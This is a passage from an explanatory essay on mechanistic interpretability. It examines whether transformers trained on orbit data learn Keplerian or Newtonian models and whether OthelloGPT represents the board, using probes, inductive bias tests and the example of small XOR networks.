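where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Take a planet on a circular orbit (a circle is also an ellipse) of radius 1 around a sun at the origin, in units that make G times the sun's mass equal to 1. Its last two positions, 0.1 units of time apart, were (0.9950, −0.0998) and (1, 0). A follower of Kepler recognises the circle, knows that a planet on it covers an angle of 0.1 radians in that time, and reads the next position off the curve: (cos 0.1, sin 0.1), or (0.9950, 0.0998). A follower of Newton carries the last movement forward and corrects it for the sun's pull:

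next = 2 × now − before + (time step)² × acceleration

The acceleration is 1 towards the sun, or (−1, 0). The horizontal coordinate is therefore 2 − 0.9950 − 0.01 = 0.9950, and the vertical coordinate is 0 + 0.0998 + 0 = 0.0998. The answers agree to four decimal places, and a shorter time step would bring them closer.

As in the card game, correct answers may not show how someone reached them, but a change in the situation might. Suppose a collision changes the planet's velocity. Someone using Newton's laws can keep predicting from any two positions after the collision, but someone who fits one ellipse to all the past positions will be mixing points from two orbits.

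### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded each body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and replaced every position with its bin numbers. This produced 20 billion tokens, the discrete symbols that a transformer reads and writes. The network had 109 million weights and was trained only to predict the next position. It received no masses, velocities or forces.

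The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 for solar systems it had not seen in training. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Even a hundred steps ahead, the model's squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. This method is valid because Newton's law implies the same ellipses, but it means nothing in the training data favoured forces over ellipses.

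### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues tested the network's inductive bias by seeing how it extends a small amount of new data. Despite its name, their "inductive bias probe" does not read the network's activations. As with the clinic network, finding one of Newton's quantities there would not have shown that the network uses it.

The test starts from a postulated world model, which here means a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). It then goes as follows:

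1. Invent a task in which the right answer depends only on the state, for example by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Take a copy of the trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on a few examples of the task.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in these experiments, and see which inputs tend to get the same prediction.

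Write m_D(x) for the prediction that a copy makes for input x after fine-tuning on the dataset D. For tasks with two labels, the test yields two measures:

R-IB = probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states. The test needs both because a network that gave every input the same answer would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

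For an invented example, suppose that a network has learned to continue records of dogs entering and leaving a waiting room, and that the postulated state is the number of dogs in the room. Four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

| Copy | "in" (1 dog) | "in, in, out" (1 dog) | "in, in" (2 dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two records that leave one dog in the room get the same prediction from copies 2 and 3 only, so R-IB is 2/4, or 0.5. There are eight comparisons between a one-dog record and the two-dog record, and the predictions agree in six of them, so D-IB is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. A network that counted dogs would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because two states with random labels share a label half the time. (Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that a perfect score is 1 on both.)

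The network in the example has a consistent bias, but it differs from the postulated one. The network always makes the same prediction for "in" and "in, in", which suggests that it sorts records by whether the last dog came or went. A test only for the number of dogs would give two poor scores and could easily miss this bias.

Networks sometimes pass this test. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on moves left and right along a row of positions. These networks had a strong bias towards the true position when the row was short, but the bias was weaker for longer rows.

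Planets need a different version, because the Newtonian state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which vary continuously. Each invented task was a random weighted sum of the six numbers that described the state. Since two orbits hardly ever share a state exactly, the test asks how close the predictions for two inputs are:

I(x, x′) = − average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

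Vafa and colleagues compared this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. If the network generalized from data according to Newtonian state, it would make similar predictions for two inputs whenever the oracle did. Instead, after fine-tuning on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, it made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

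### Five formulas for gravity

The same researchers then trained the network to predict forces directly. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and supplied the true force vector at 1% of the points. They rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length 1. On a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the correct vector therefore pointed at the sun and had a length close to 1 throughout. The network predicted the forces poorly, but an oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted them well.

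For a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies, and got five formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
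|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found m₁m₂/r² every time.

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't include distance. The force they give also varies little, since the cosine of a number between −1 and 1 is always between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from the Earth's distance to Neptune's, thirty times as far out, would make the sun's pull on it 900 times weaker.

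Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples differed only in which 1,000 points they contained. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits well, it may well return a different poor fit for each sample. So the table is good evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple law of masses and distance, but weak evidence that the network had a separate law for each of the five samples.

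The comparison with the oracle may also have been unfair, because the oracle received the masses while the network had to infer them from positions, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The network could in principle have worked out the missing factor from the two true forces it was given for each test system, but that is a harder task. This problem does not affect the experiment with arrows, because the rescaling had already removed the masses. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies in such a pair move noticeably, so their positions carry information about their masses. The network still had a poor bias towards the Newtonian state, and the formula came out as m₁/exp(r), which at least weakens with distance but is not the law of gravity.

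### Positions as 7,000 unrelated names

The way the network represents the bins may be part of the trouble. The 7,000 bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the sun). A planet one unit to the right of the sun has a horizontal coordinate in bin 3,570, and bin 3,571 is about two million kilometres further on. But the network starts with a separate list of 768 random numbers, called an embedding, for each bin. Before training, it therefore represents bin 3,570 as no more closely related to bin 3,571 than to bin 70, which is 50 astronomical units away.

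Dividing the coordinates into bins is thus an ontological assumption, although nobody intended it as one. Coordinates have an order and distances between them, whereas tokens are just 7,000 names for places, and the network has to learn from the data which places are close together. Binning therefore removes the distances that Newton's law depends on. Vafa and colleagues used bins because the network predicted better with them than with continuous coordinates.

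Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, checked how much of it the network had recovered. They searched the embeddings of the earlier team's released network for a direction along which the bins lined up in the right order. The best direction for each coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 astronomical units, that means a typical error of about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

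Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot work out distances reliably, let alone forces. This is plausible but not quite proven, because the same network predicted the next position almost perfectly, so it must have handled positions far more precisely than this one linear reading suggests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form.

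They also measured what makes such a map hard to learn, using small transformers trained on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Fine bins allow precise predictions, but the network needs a lot of data to learn which bins are neighbours.

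A controlled experiment in *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) supports the suspicion about bins. Raju trained small networks on simulated physical systems, keeping the inputs in bins and changing only the outputs from bins to continuous numbers. Raju then measured how much the internal arrangement of the examples became distorted when noise altered 1% of the input values. On a chaotic system, continuous outputs reduced the distortion by a factor of 2.8 in a transformer and 8.5 in a hybrid network. Yet the networks with binned outputs had reproduced a standard measure of the system's chaos to within 3%, so their outputs showed little sign of the distortion.

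Networks that use bins can still learn something about forces, however. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained similar transformers, also with 7,000 bins, and then fine-tuned them on 25 true forces per orbit. They scored each predicted force direction by the cosine of the angle between it and the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.337. A network that used positions relative to the star, and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a body would change from one moment to the next, averaged 0.544.

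Giving the network true forces during its original training did not reliably help it learn forces later. The network trained this way beat the plain network in only 21 of 48 comparisons. The design that predicted future positions most accurately on ordinary test orbits did worse than the plain network on force directions, at 0.246. The force results come from one training run per design, so the ranking could easily change, but they do not support the idea that networks learn forces as they get better at prediction.

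### Ellipses from a long window, forces from a short one

Liu and colleagues went back to continuous coordinates, where nearby places have nearby numbers. With these coordinates, though, small errors build up when a network predicts a long stretch of an orbit from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. To reduce this problem, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, bins could do better when data was plentiful, which may be why the earlier team preferred them.

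They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use for each prediction. The shortest was two, which is all the follower of Newton used in the worked example. The longest was 100, which covers enough of the orbit to fit an ellipse well.

To find out what each network had learned, they trained linear probes on the activations at many points inside it and reported the best result for each quantity. Kepler's quantities were half the length and half the width of the ellipse, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the place where the planet comes closest to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits. Newton's quantities were the strength of the force and its horizontal and vertical components.

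| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained, while 0.999 leaves a thousandth, so the differences are larger than they look. As the context length increased from 2 to 100, the networks became steadily more Keplerian and less Newtonian. The Keplerian networks also made better long-range predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

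Liu and colleagues produced their orbits by calculating the sun's pull step by step, whereas the 2025 study used Kepler's equation. The network trained on the force-based simulation still encoded ellipses, because nothing in the orbits would let a network detect how they were produced.

Every orbit in the experiment had the same sun, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depends only on the planet's position, which is part of the input. Both networks therefore receive the information needed to calculate the force. The probes test only whether that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can read.

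The components of the force can appear in such a form even if the network never calculates forces. In the worked example, adding the next and previous horizontal coordinates and subtracting twice the present one gives 0.9950 + 0.9950 − 2 = −0.01, which is the acceleration times the square of the time step. If the steps are short, a linear probe could therefore recover the components from any network that held three successive positions precisely enough. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so a linear probe can't recover it this way. The result for strength is therefore better evidence that the network had computed something like a force.

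An intervention would be better evidence still. One could change the activations that encode the ellipse's size and check whether the predicted positions moved onto a larger ellipse. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, so they have a good case that their networks encode ellipses or forces but a weaker one that the networks use them to make predictions.

If Newton had owned a machine with a short enough window, he might have found something more useful inside it than the tangle the Hookers imagined. But training a probe for forces requires a list of the true forces, so he would already have had to know the law, or at least have guessed it. Liu and colleagues mention this limitation, which is a practical instance of the indirectness claim.

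### What the missing forces show

The designers' choices helped determine which ontology these networks learned. Both networks could predict orbits, but the context length influenced whether they encoded them as ellipses or as the effects of a force. Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as simple and general, which is fair for smoothness and resistance to noise but less so for the context length of two. They chose two because Newton's law relates a planet's next position to its present and previous ones, and someone who did not know the law would have had no particular reason to stop at two.

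The 2025 failure is evidence against one postulated ontology. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs someone to propose a world model, and that this is a limitation for anyone who wants to know what representation a network really uses. In the version with two labels, it at least doesn't matter how the proposed states are described, because the measures depend only on which inputs share a state. The version for orbits is less forgiving. Its tasks were weighted sums of Newtonian quantities, and a simple quantity in one account can be a complicated one in the other. In the units of the worked example, half the length a of the ellipse is given by

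1/a = 2/r − v²

where v is the planet's speed. A network that worked with ellipses might therefore find it easy to learn a new task about the size of an orbit and awkward to learn one about the planet's sideways velocity. It could get a poor score while encoding the orbit perfectly well.

Nobody in this exchange has shown that the 2025 network encodes ellipses, although the title of a blog post by Liu, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws? They learn Kepler's laws!* (2026), suggests that it does. Liu's team found ellipses in their own networks, which had continuous coordinates. For the released 2025 network, they reported only the quality of its map of space.

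The network may have learned neither account. Vafa and colleagues think it relied on piecemeal shortcuts, and a system can do well without an accurate internal model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested simulated robots that learn to predict the effects of their actions. One could swing up a pendulum from camera images although its internal predictions were nearly worthless. Its performance dropped sharply when it had to plan with those predictions alone, because other parts of the network had been compensating for them. But even shortcuts would have to sort orbits into cases, so a network that relies on them might still have an ontology, though an untidy one.

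The two teams also disagree about what a world model is for. Liu points out that people can predict the flight of a ball without knowing Newton's equations, and concludes that several world models can work equally well for a single task. Vafa accepts that Kepler's and Newton's models predicted orbits equally well, but adds in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that "what Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks". That is a good reason to want Newtonian networks, particularly for scientific research, but it doesn't show that a network relying on ellipses would lack an ontology, since Kepler relied on ellipses and had one.

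Liu suggests training networks on more varied kinds of motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting a simple curve no longer works. Three bodies of similar mass that attract one another do not generally follow ellipses, so a network that had to predict both these bodies and planets could not rely on Kepler's account alone.

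## Othello: a board that appears only when the right question is asked

What a network ought to represent is clearer for the board game Othello than for planetary orbits, where more than one view was reasonable. The state of a game is the contents of 64 squares and whose turn it is, and a short program can work it out exactly from the list of moves. If a network trained only on such lists represents the board, researchers should be able to find that representation. But two teams examined the same network with linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations. Because they had labelled the discs differently, one team found hardly any trace of the board and the other found nearly all of it.

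In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black for one and white for the other, on an eight-by-eight grid that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Here are the first four squares of the top row at some point in a game:

```
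A1      A2      A3      A4
black   white   white   empty
```

Black may play A4 on its turn, which turns A2 and A3 black, but nothing in this row allows white to play there. One move can flip discs in several directions at once, so a list of who placed each disc doesn't show who owns it now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and learned to predict the next one. The names of the squares started out as unrelated symbols, like the bins for planetary positions, and nothing in the input described a grid, two players or changes of colour. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because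 a second network, trained without any of the games that open with C5 (about a quarter of all possible games), still had an illegal top prediction in only 0.02% of cases on games it had never seen.

### Black, white or empty

To find out whether the network contained a board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. They were wrong about at least 20% of squares in every layer, and they were wrong about 27% to 29% even on a network with random weights. (Someone who always guessed "empty" would be wrong about 47%.)

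They then tried nonlinear probes, which are small networks with a hidden layer. In the best layer, these probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% in the same layer of an untrained network. The comparison matters because even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves, and a powerful enough probe could use it to work out the flips. These probes evidently could not, so the trained network must have done most of that computation.

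Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated the adjustment in each of them. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.72 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have relied on memory of similar games.

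At this point it looked as though the network had a board but stored it in some complicated, nonlinear form.

### Mine, yours or empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% with the old ones.

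For the row above, the labels are:

| Square | Colour | If black is to move | If white is to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | black | mine | yours |
| A2 | white | yours | mine |
| A3 | white | yours | mine |
| A4 | empty | empty | empty |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the colours and the new labels without losing information. But a linear probe can't, even if the activations also encode whose turn it is. To see why, suppose a network stores two numbers. One, h, is 1 if the disc on A1 is mine and −1 if it is yours. The other, u, is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

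| Disc on A1 | To move | h | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 1 | 1 |
| black | white | −1 | −1 |
| white | black | −1 | 1 |
| white | white | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "mine" needs only h, but one for "black" needs numbers a, b and c that make ah + bu + c positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. The first two rows require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The last two require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. No c satisfies both, so the probe must get at least one of the four cases wrong.

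A nonlinear probe has no such trouble. With two hidden units it can compute

ReLU(h + u) + ReLU(−h − u)

which is 2 whenever the disc is black and 0 whenever it is white. This is the kind of probe that had worked for Li and colleagues. Their nonlinear probe could combine the owner with the turn to recover the colour, and their linear probe could not.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the new labels also suit the task better, because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. Either player can play A4 if the discs in a line from it run "yours, yours, mine", whereas a rule about colours would need one version for black and another for white. The paper also found that a linear probe with these labels succeeds even on a single-layer network.

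The training data also contains no colours. A game with red and blue discs would produce exactly the same lists of moves. "Black" is the experimenters' name for the player who went first, and there was no particular reason for the network to track whether each disc was black.

Nanda and colleagues used the linear directions to edit the board much more simply. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations in every layer. This left 0.10 mistakes per position, slightly fewer than the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. They also found attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier moves) that drew on only every other move, some using the player's own moves and others the opponent's.

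The first linear probes had looked for the colour of the pieces and failed to find it. Someone who had stopped there might have reported that the network had no simple representation of the board, when it had a very simple one under a description that nobody had tried. This is a clear instance of the indirectness claim, and a slightly worrying one, because almost any observer of the game would have chosen to describe the board by colour.

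### Measuring against a board without flips

Is a probe accuracy of 75% or 99% impressive? It depends on how much of the board one could guess without following the game properly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy that a predictor can reach from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is what it could reach from all of it. The useful figure is then

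(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

or the share of the gap that the probe recovers.

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. Garg's floor comes from a predictor that receives, among other things, whether anyone has played on a square, how long ago and which player, but does not compute flips. In effect it uses the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. It gets about 80% of all squares right, largely because empty squares are easy, but only 64% of occupied squares.

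| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

(Garg calculated the shares before rounding.) The linear probe for colours does worse than someone who ignores flips, so its 74% is no evidence of a board. The linear probe for mine and yours recovers nearly the whole gap, which is possible only if the network has computed the effects of flips.

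The low share in the middle row is weak evidence against the original study, because it mostly reflects Garg's use of fewer training examples for the probes. If we put the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported into the same formula, the share is a little over 90%. A better floor might lower all of these figures, since Garg's predictor doesn't account for which discs are likely to have flipped. Like any probe results, the figures don't show what the network uses.

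### Many small rules

A person following a game from a list of moves would probably update the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move to do this for a whole game. This one has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must compute the board some other way.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues concluded that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One of their examples, quoted in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), is a hidden unit that follows roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, but it doesn't check who owned B4 and C4, or whether another of the opponent's discs closes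 the line. Other units have to correct it when it is wrong.

I don't think using a collection of rough rules means that the network has no real model of the game, as some readers conclude. Such a collection can still produce an accurate board, and the probes show that this one does. A reader of Lin and colleagues' post also suggested that it may be close to the best this architecture can do. But the rules do undermine the idea that the network has learned flipping as a single general operation that applies the same way everywhere on the board.

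Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each hidden unit, they built a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the unit's activation. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. Many of these units detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by one of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. The network still predicted legal moves well when Singh and colleagues replaced the units with their decision trees, but did much worse when they removed the units.

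Singh and colleagues then switched off only the units for a single pattern. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The difference suggests that the units do what their trees describe, but the network must have other ways of finding the same moves, because the probability usually didn't fall that far. They mention that their method can't capture circuits that pass on changes of ownership without following any compact rule.

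The argument about boards tends to leave out patterns of this kind. A diagonal that makes a move legal is more than the state of one square and less than a whole board or a full set of legal moves. However, the search could only find patterns that its questions allowed, and Singh and colleagues had already chosen most of the terms for those questions when they gave the trees their inputs: the status of each square (mine, yours or empty), the last move, and the discs it had flipped.

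### Other networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would turn one network's activations into another's. When they fitted the map on matching positions, the aligned activations for random games had an average cosine similarity of 74% to 93%, depending on the pair of networks. They consider this much stronger evidence for a shared board than the earlier probes provided.

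I find this evidence weaker. The networks in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games they still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Whatever they had in common wasn't yet a reliable representation of the board. Networks that read the same moves could also agree closely on which squares were filled and how far the game had gone without agreeing on any of the flips. In the examples Yuan and Søgaard display, the embedding closest to that of a predicted square is the embedding of a neighbouring square. This is better evidence that the networks learned some of the grid, but it doesn't show whether they tracked which player owned each square.

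### What the network does with a new task

The evidence so far concerns a network playing the game it was trained on. To study new tasks, Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello, with the board as the postulated state. They gave the boards random labels and fine-tuned each copy of the network on 100 examples. Whether the pieces are described by colour or as "mine" and "yours" makes no difference to this test.

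| Transformer | R-IB (same board, same prediction) | D-IB (different boards told apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to play Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the trained networks group together boards with the same legal moves. Suppose that A2 in the example row were black instead of white:

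```
A1      A2      A3      A4
black   black   white   empty
```

Black could still play A4. As long as A2 doesn't matter in any other direction, the two boards allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't immediately need to distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues split the D-IB score by whether the different boards had the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.458 when they did and 0.625 when they didn't. All five types of network they tested scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When they fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

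The network does tend to merge boards that have the same legal moves, but this explains very little of its low score. The D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves, 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, and 0.624 for all pairs of different boards. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore have been rare, probably no more than about 1% of the total. A network that sorted positions purely by legal moves would also score 0 on pairs with the same legal moves and 1 on the rest, far from the scores observed.

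A network might even have a low D-IB because it represents the board. If it represents the board as 64 separate squares, it will tend to give similar predictions for two boards that differ by one disc. That tendency is sensible, but it lowers the network's D-IB when labels are random, because the two boards then get unrelated labels. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike than most, which could explain some of the gap between 0.458 and 0.625.

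The R-IB score is harder to explain away. A network that relies on the board alone should make the same prediction for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, but the predictions often differed. However, Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also encode which discs the last move flipped, and this can differ between two routes to the same board. A fine-tuned copy may well have used such differences.

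There are also reasons to be cautious about these scores. Vafa and colleagues took their positions from 210 openings of ten moves each, so the test covers only the start of the game. The scores also depend heavily on the number of examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.363. With 500 it was 0.853, while its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578.

On less artificial tasks, training on Othello helped a lot. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to say which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that started from random weights was right 75.4% of the time, and one that had first learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time. Nobody could work out who has more discs from the legal moves alone, so the trained network brought more to this task than sets of legal moves.

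### A board, a set of moves, or neither

These results have three possible readings. The network may be committed to a board, meaning that it tracks the state of each square and relies on it to choose moves. It may be committed only to sets of legal moves, so that it does not distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves. Or it may have neither category, only many local rules that happen to give the right answers.

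Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend the claim that the Othello network represents the board, and they consider an objection based on climate models. A climate model produces jet streams, and an expert could find them in its numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. According to the objection, the board may be in the Othello network only in that way.

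They reply with three arguments. First, the board can be read linearly, so it isn't hidden in a complicated encoding. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so a two-dimensional plot of them looks like the grid. Third, editing the represented board changes the moves the network predicts. They are cautious about the second argument because Li and colleagues had found a weaker version of the same pattern with probes trained on random projections of the moves, and nobody had shown that the network uses the arrangement.

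The other two arguments don't really answer the objection, because jet streams would pass both tests. The average eastward wind in a band of the atmosphere is a weighted sum of a climate model's variables, and changing those winds would change the weather it predicts. The objection still has some force against the claim that the Othello network understands the board. But the network can use the board's squares as categories without understanding them, and the interventions are good evidence that it does use them this way.

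These results are also hard to explain if the network has only sets of legal moves. Changing the owner of A1 makes A4 unplayable in some positions but not in others, depending on the rest of the row. The edits had the right effects across a thousand test positions, so the network must have combined the edited square with information about the others. The probes were also right about 99.6% of all squares, which would hardly have been possible unless they could read squares that had no bearing on the current legal moves.

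The evidence for local tricks is strongest late in the game. From about mid-game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the full set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. By then few squares are empty and most of those are playable, so a shortcut such as "empty and surrounded by the opponent's discs" may be enough. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked in endgames, with 0.112 mistakes per position, so the network seems to have both a board and some shortcuts that don't use it.

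An experiment with two edits at once would separate the three readings more cleanly. Take the original row again, with black to move, and suppose that only this row matters for A4:

| Edit | A1 | A2 | A3 | Can black play A4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | mine | yours | yours | yes |
| A2 becomes mine | mine | mine | yours | yes |
| A1 becomes yours | yours | yours | yours | no |
| Both | yours | mine | yours | yes |

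Editing A2 alone changes nothing, but it determines what happens when A1 is edited too. A network that relies on a board should give all four answers. If the network has only sets of legal moves, there is no A2 for the edit to change, so making both edits should have the same result as editing A1 alone. A network with only local tricks might get common patterns right and fail on rare ones, so researchers would need to repeat the test with longer lines and unusual boards. Li et al. and Nanda et al. changed one square at a time, so their experiments don't settle this.

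Present evidence favors the board over the other two readings of the network as it plays, at least until the endgame. It is much less clear that the network relies on the board when it learns something new. But even the more modest result contradicts the no-ontology claim, because the network tracks who owns each square and uses that to choose moves. Its inputs and outputs are names of squares, and nobody gave it labels for ownership.

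The network is committed to less than a player is, however. A player would say that the disc on A2 is the same disc before and after it turns over. The network only has to represent a square that was yours and is now mine. If the players replaced each trapped disc with a new one of the other colour, the lists of moves would be identical, so the network could not have learned from its training data that there are discs at all.

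## A tiny logic network with many correct interpretations

Researchers tested two or three descriptions of the Othello board, and nobody could test every description that might fit. In a small enough network, though, one can list all the explanations of a given kind and check each one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with a handful of units, trained on logic functions. Almost all of these networks had several correct interpretations, and some had hundreds of thousands, even though one might expect networks this small to be the most likely to have only one.

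The main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An explanation of a network that computes XOR has to identify an algorithm (the simpler logic functions the network combines) and a location (the hidden units that hold the intermediate results).

### Searching from the circuit and from the algorithm

One approach is to start by locating a circuit, a part of the network that contains a path from inputs to output. Méloux and colleagues ran a circuit without the rest of the network. If it still got every answer right, they looked for a meaning for each of its units. They chose a cut-off for the unit, counted activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and checked whether some logic function could produce these values from the preceding units' 0s and 1s.

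The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for units that could hold its intermediate results. An interchange intervention tests a candidate unit by replacing its activation on one input with its activation on another, and making the same swap for the corresponding variable in the algorithm. To pass, the network and the algorithm must give the same answer for every pair of inputs.

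Méloux and colleagues used the first strategy on a network with two hidden layers of three units each and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. For the second strategy, they tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

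### Two readings of one network

An even smaller XOR network, with two hidden units, can be checked by hand:

```
h₁ = ReLU(A + B)
h₂ = ReLU(2A + 2B - 1)
y  = 3h₁ - 2h₂
```

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

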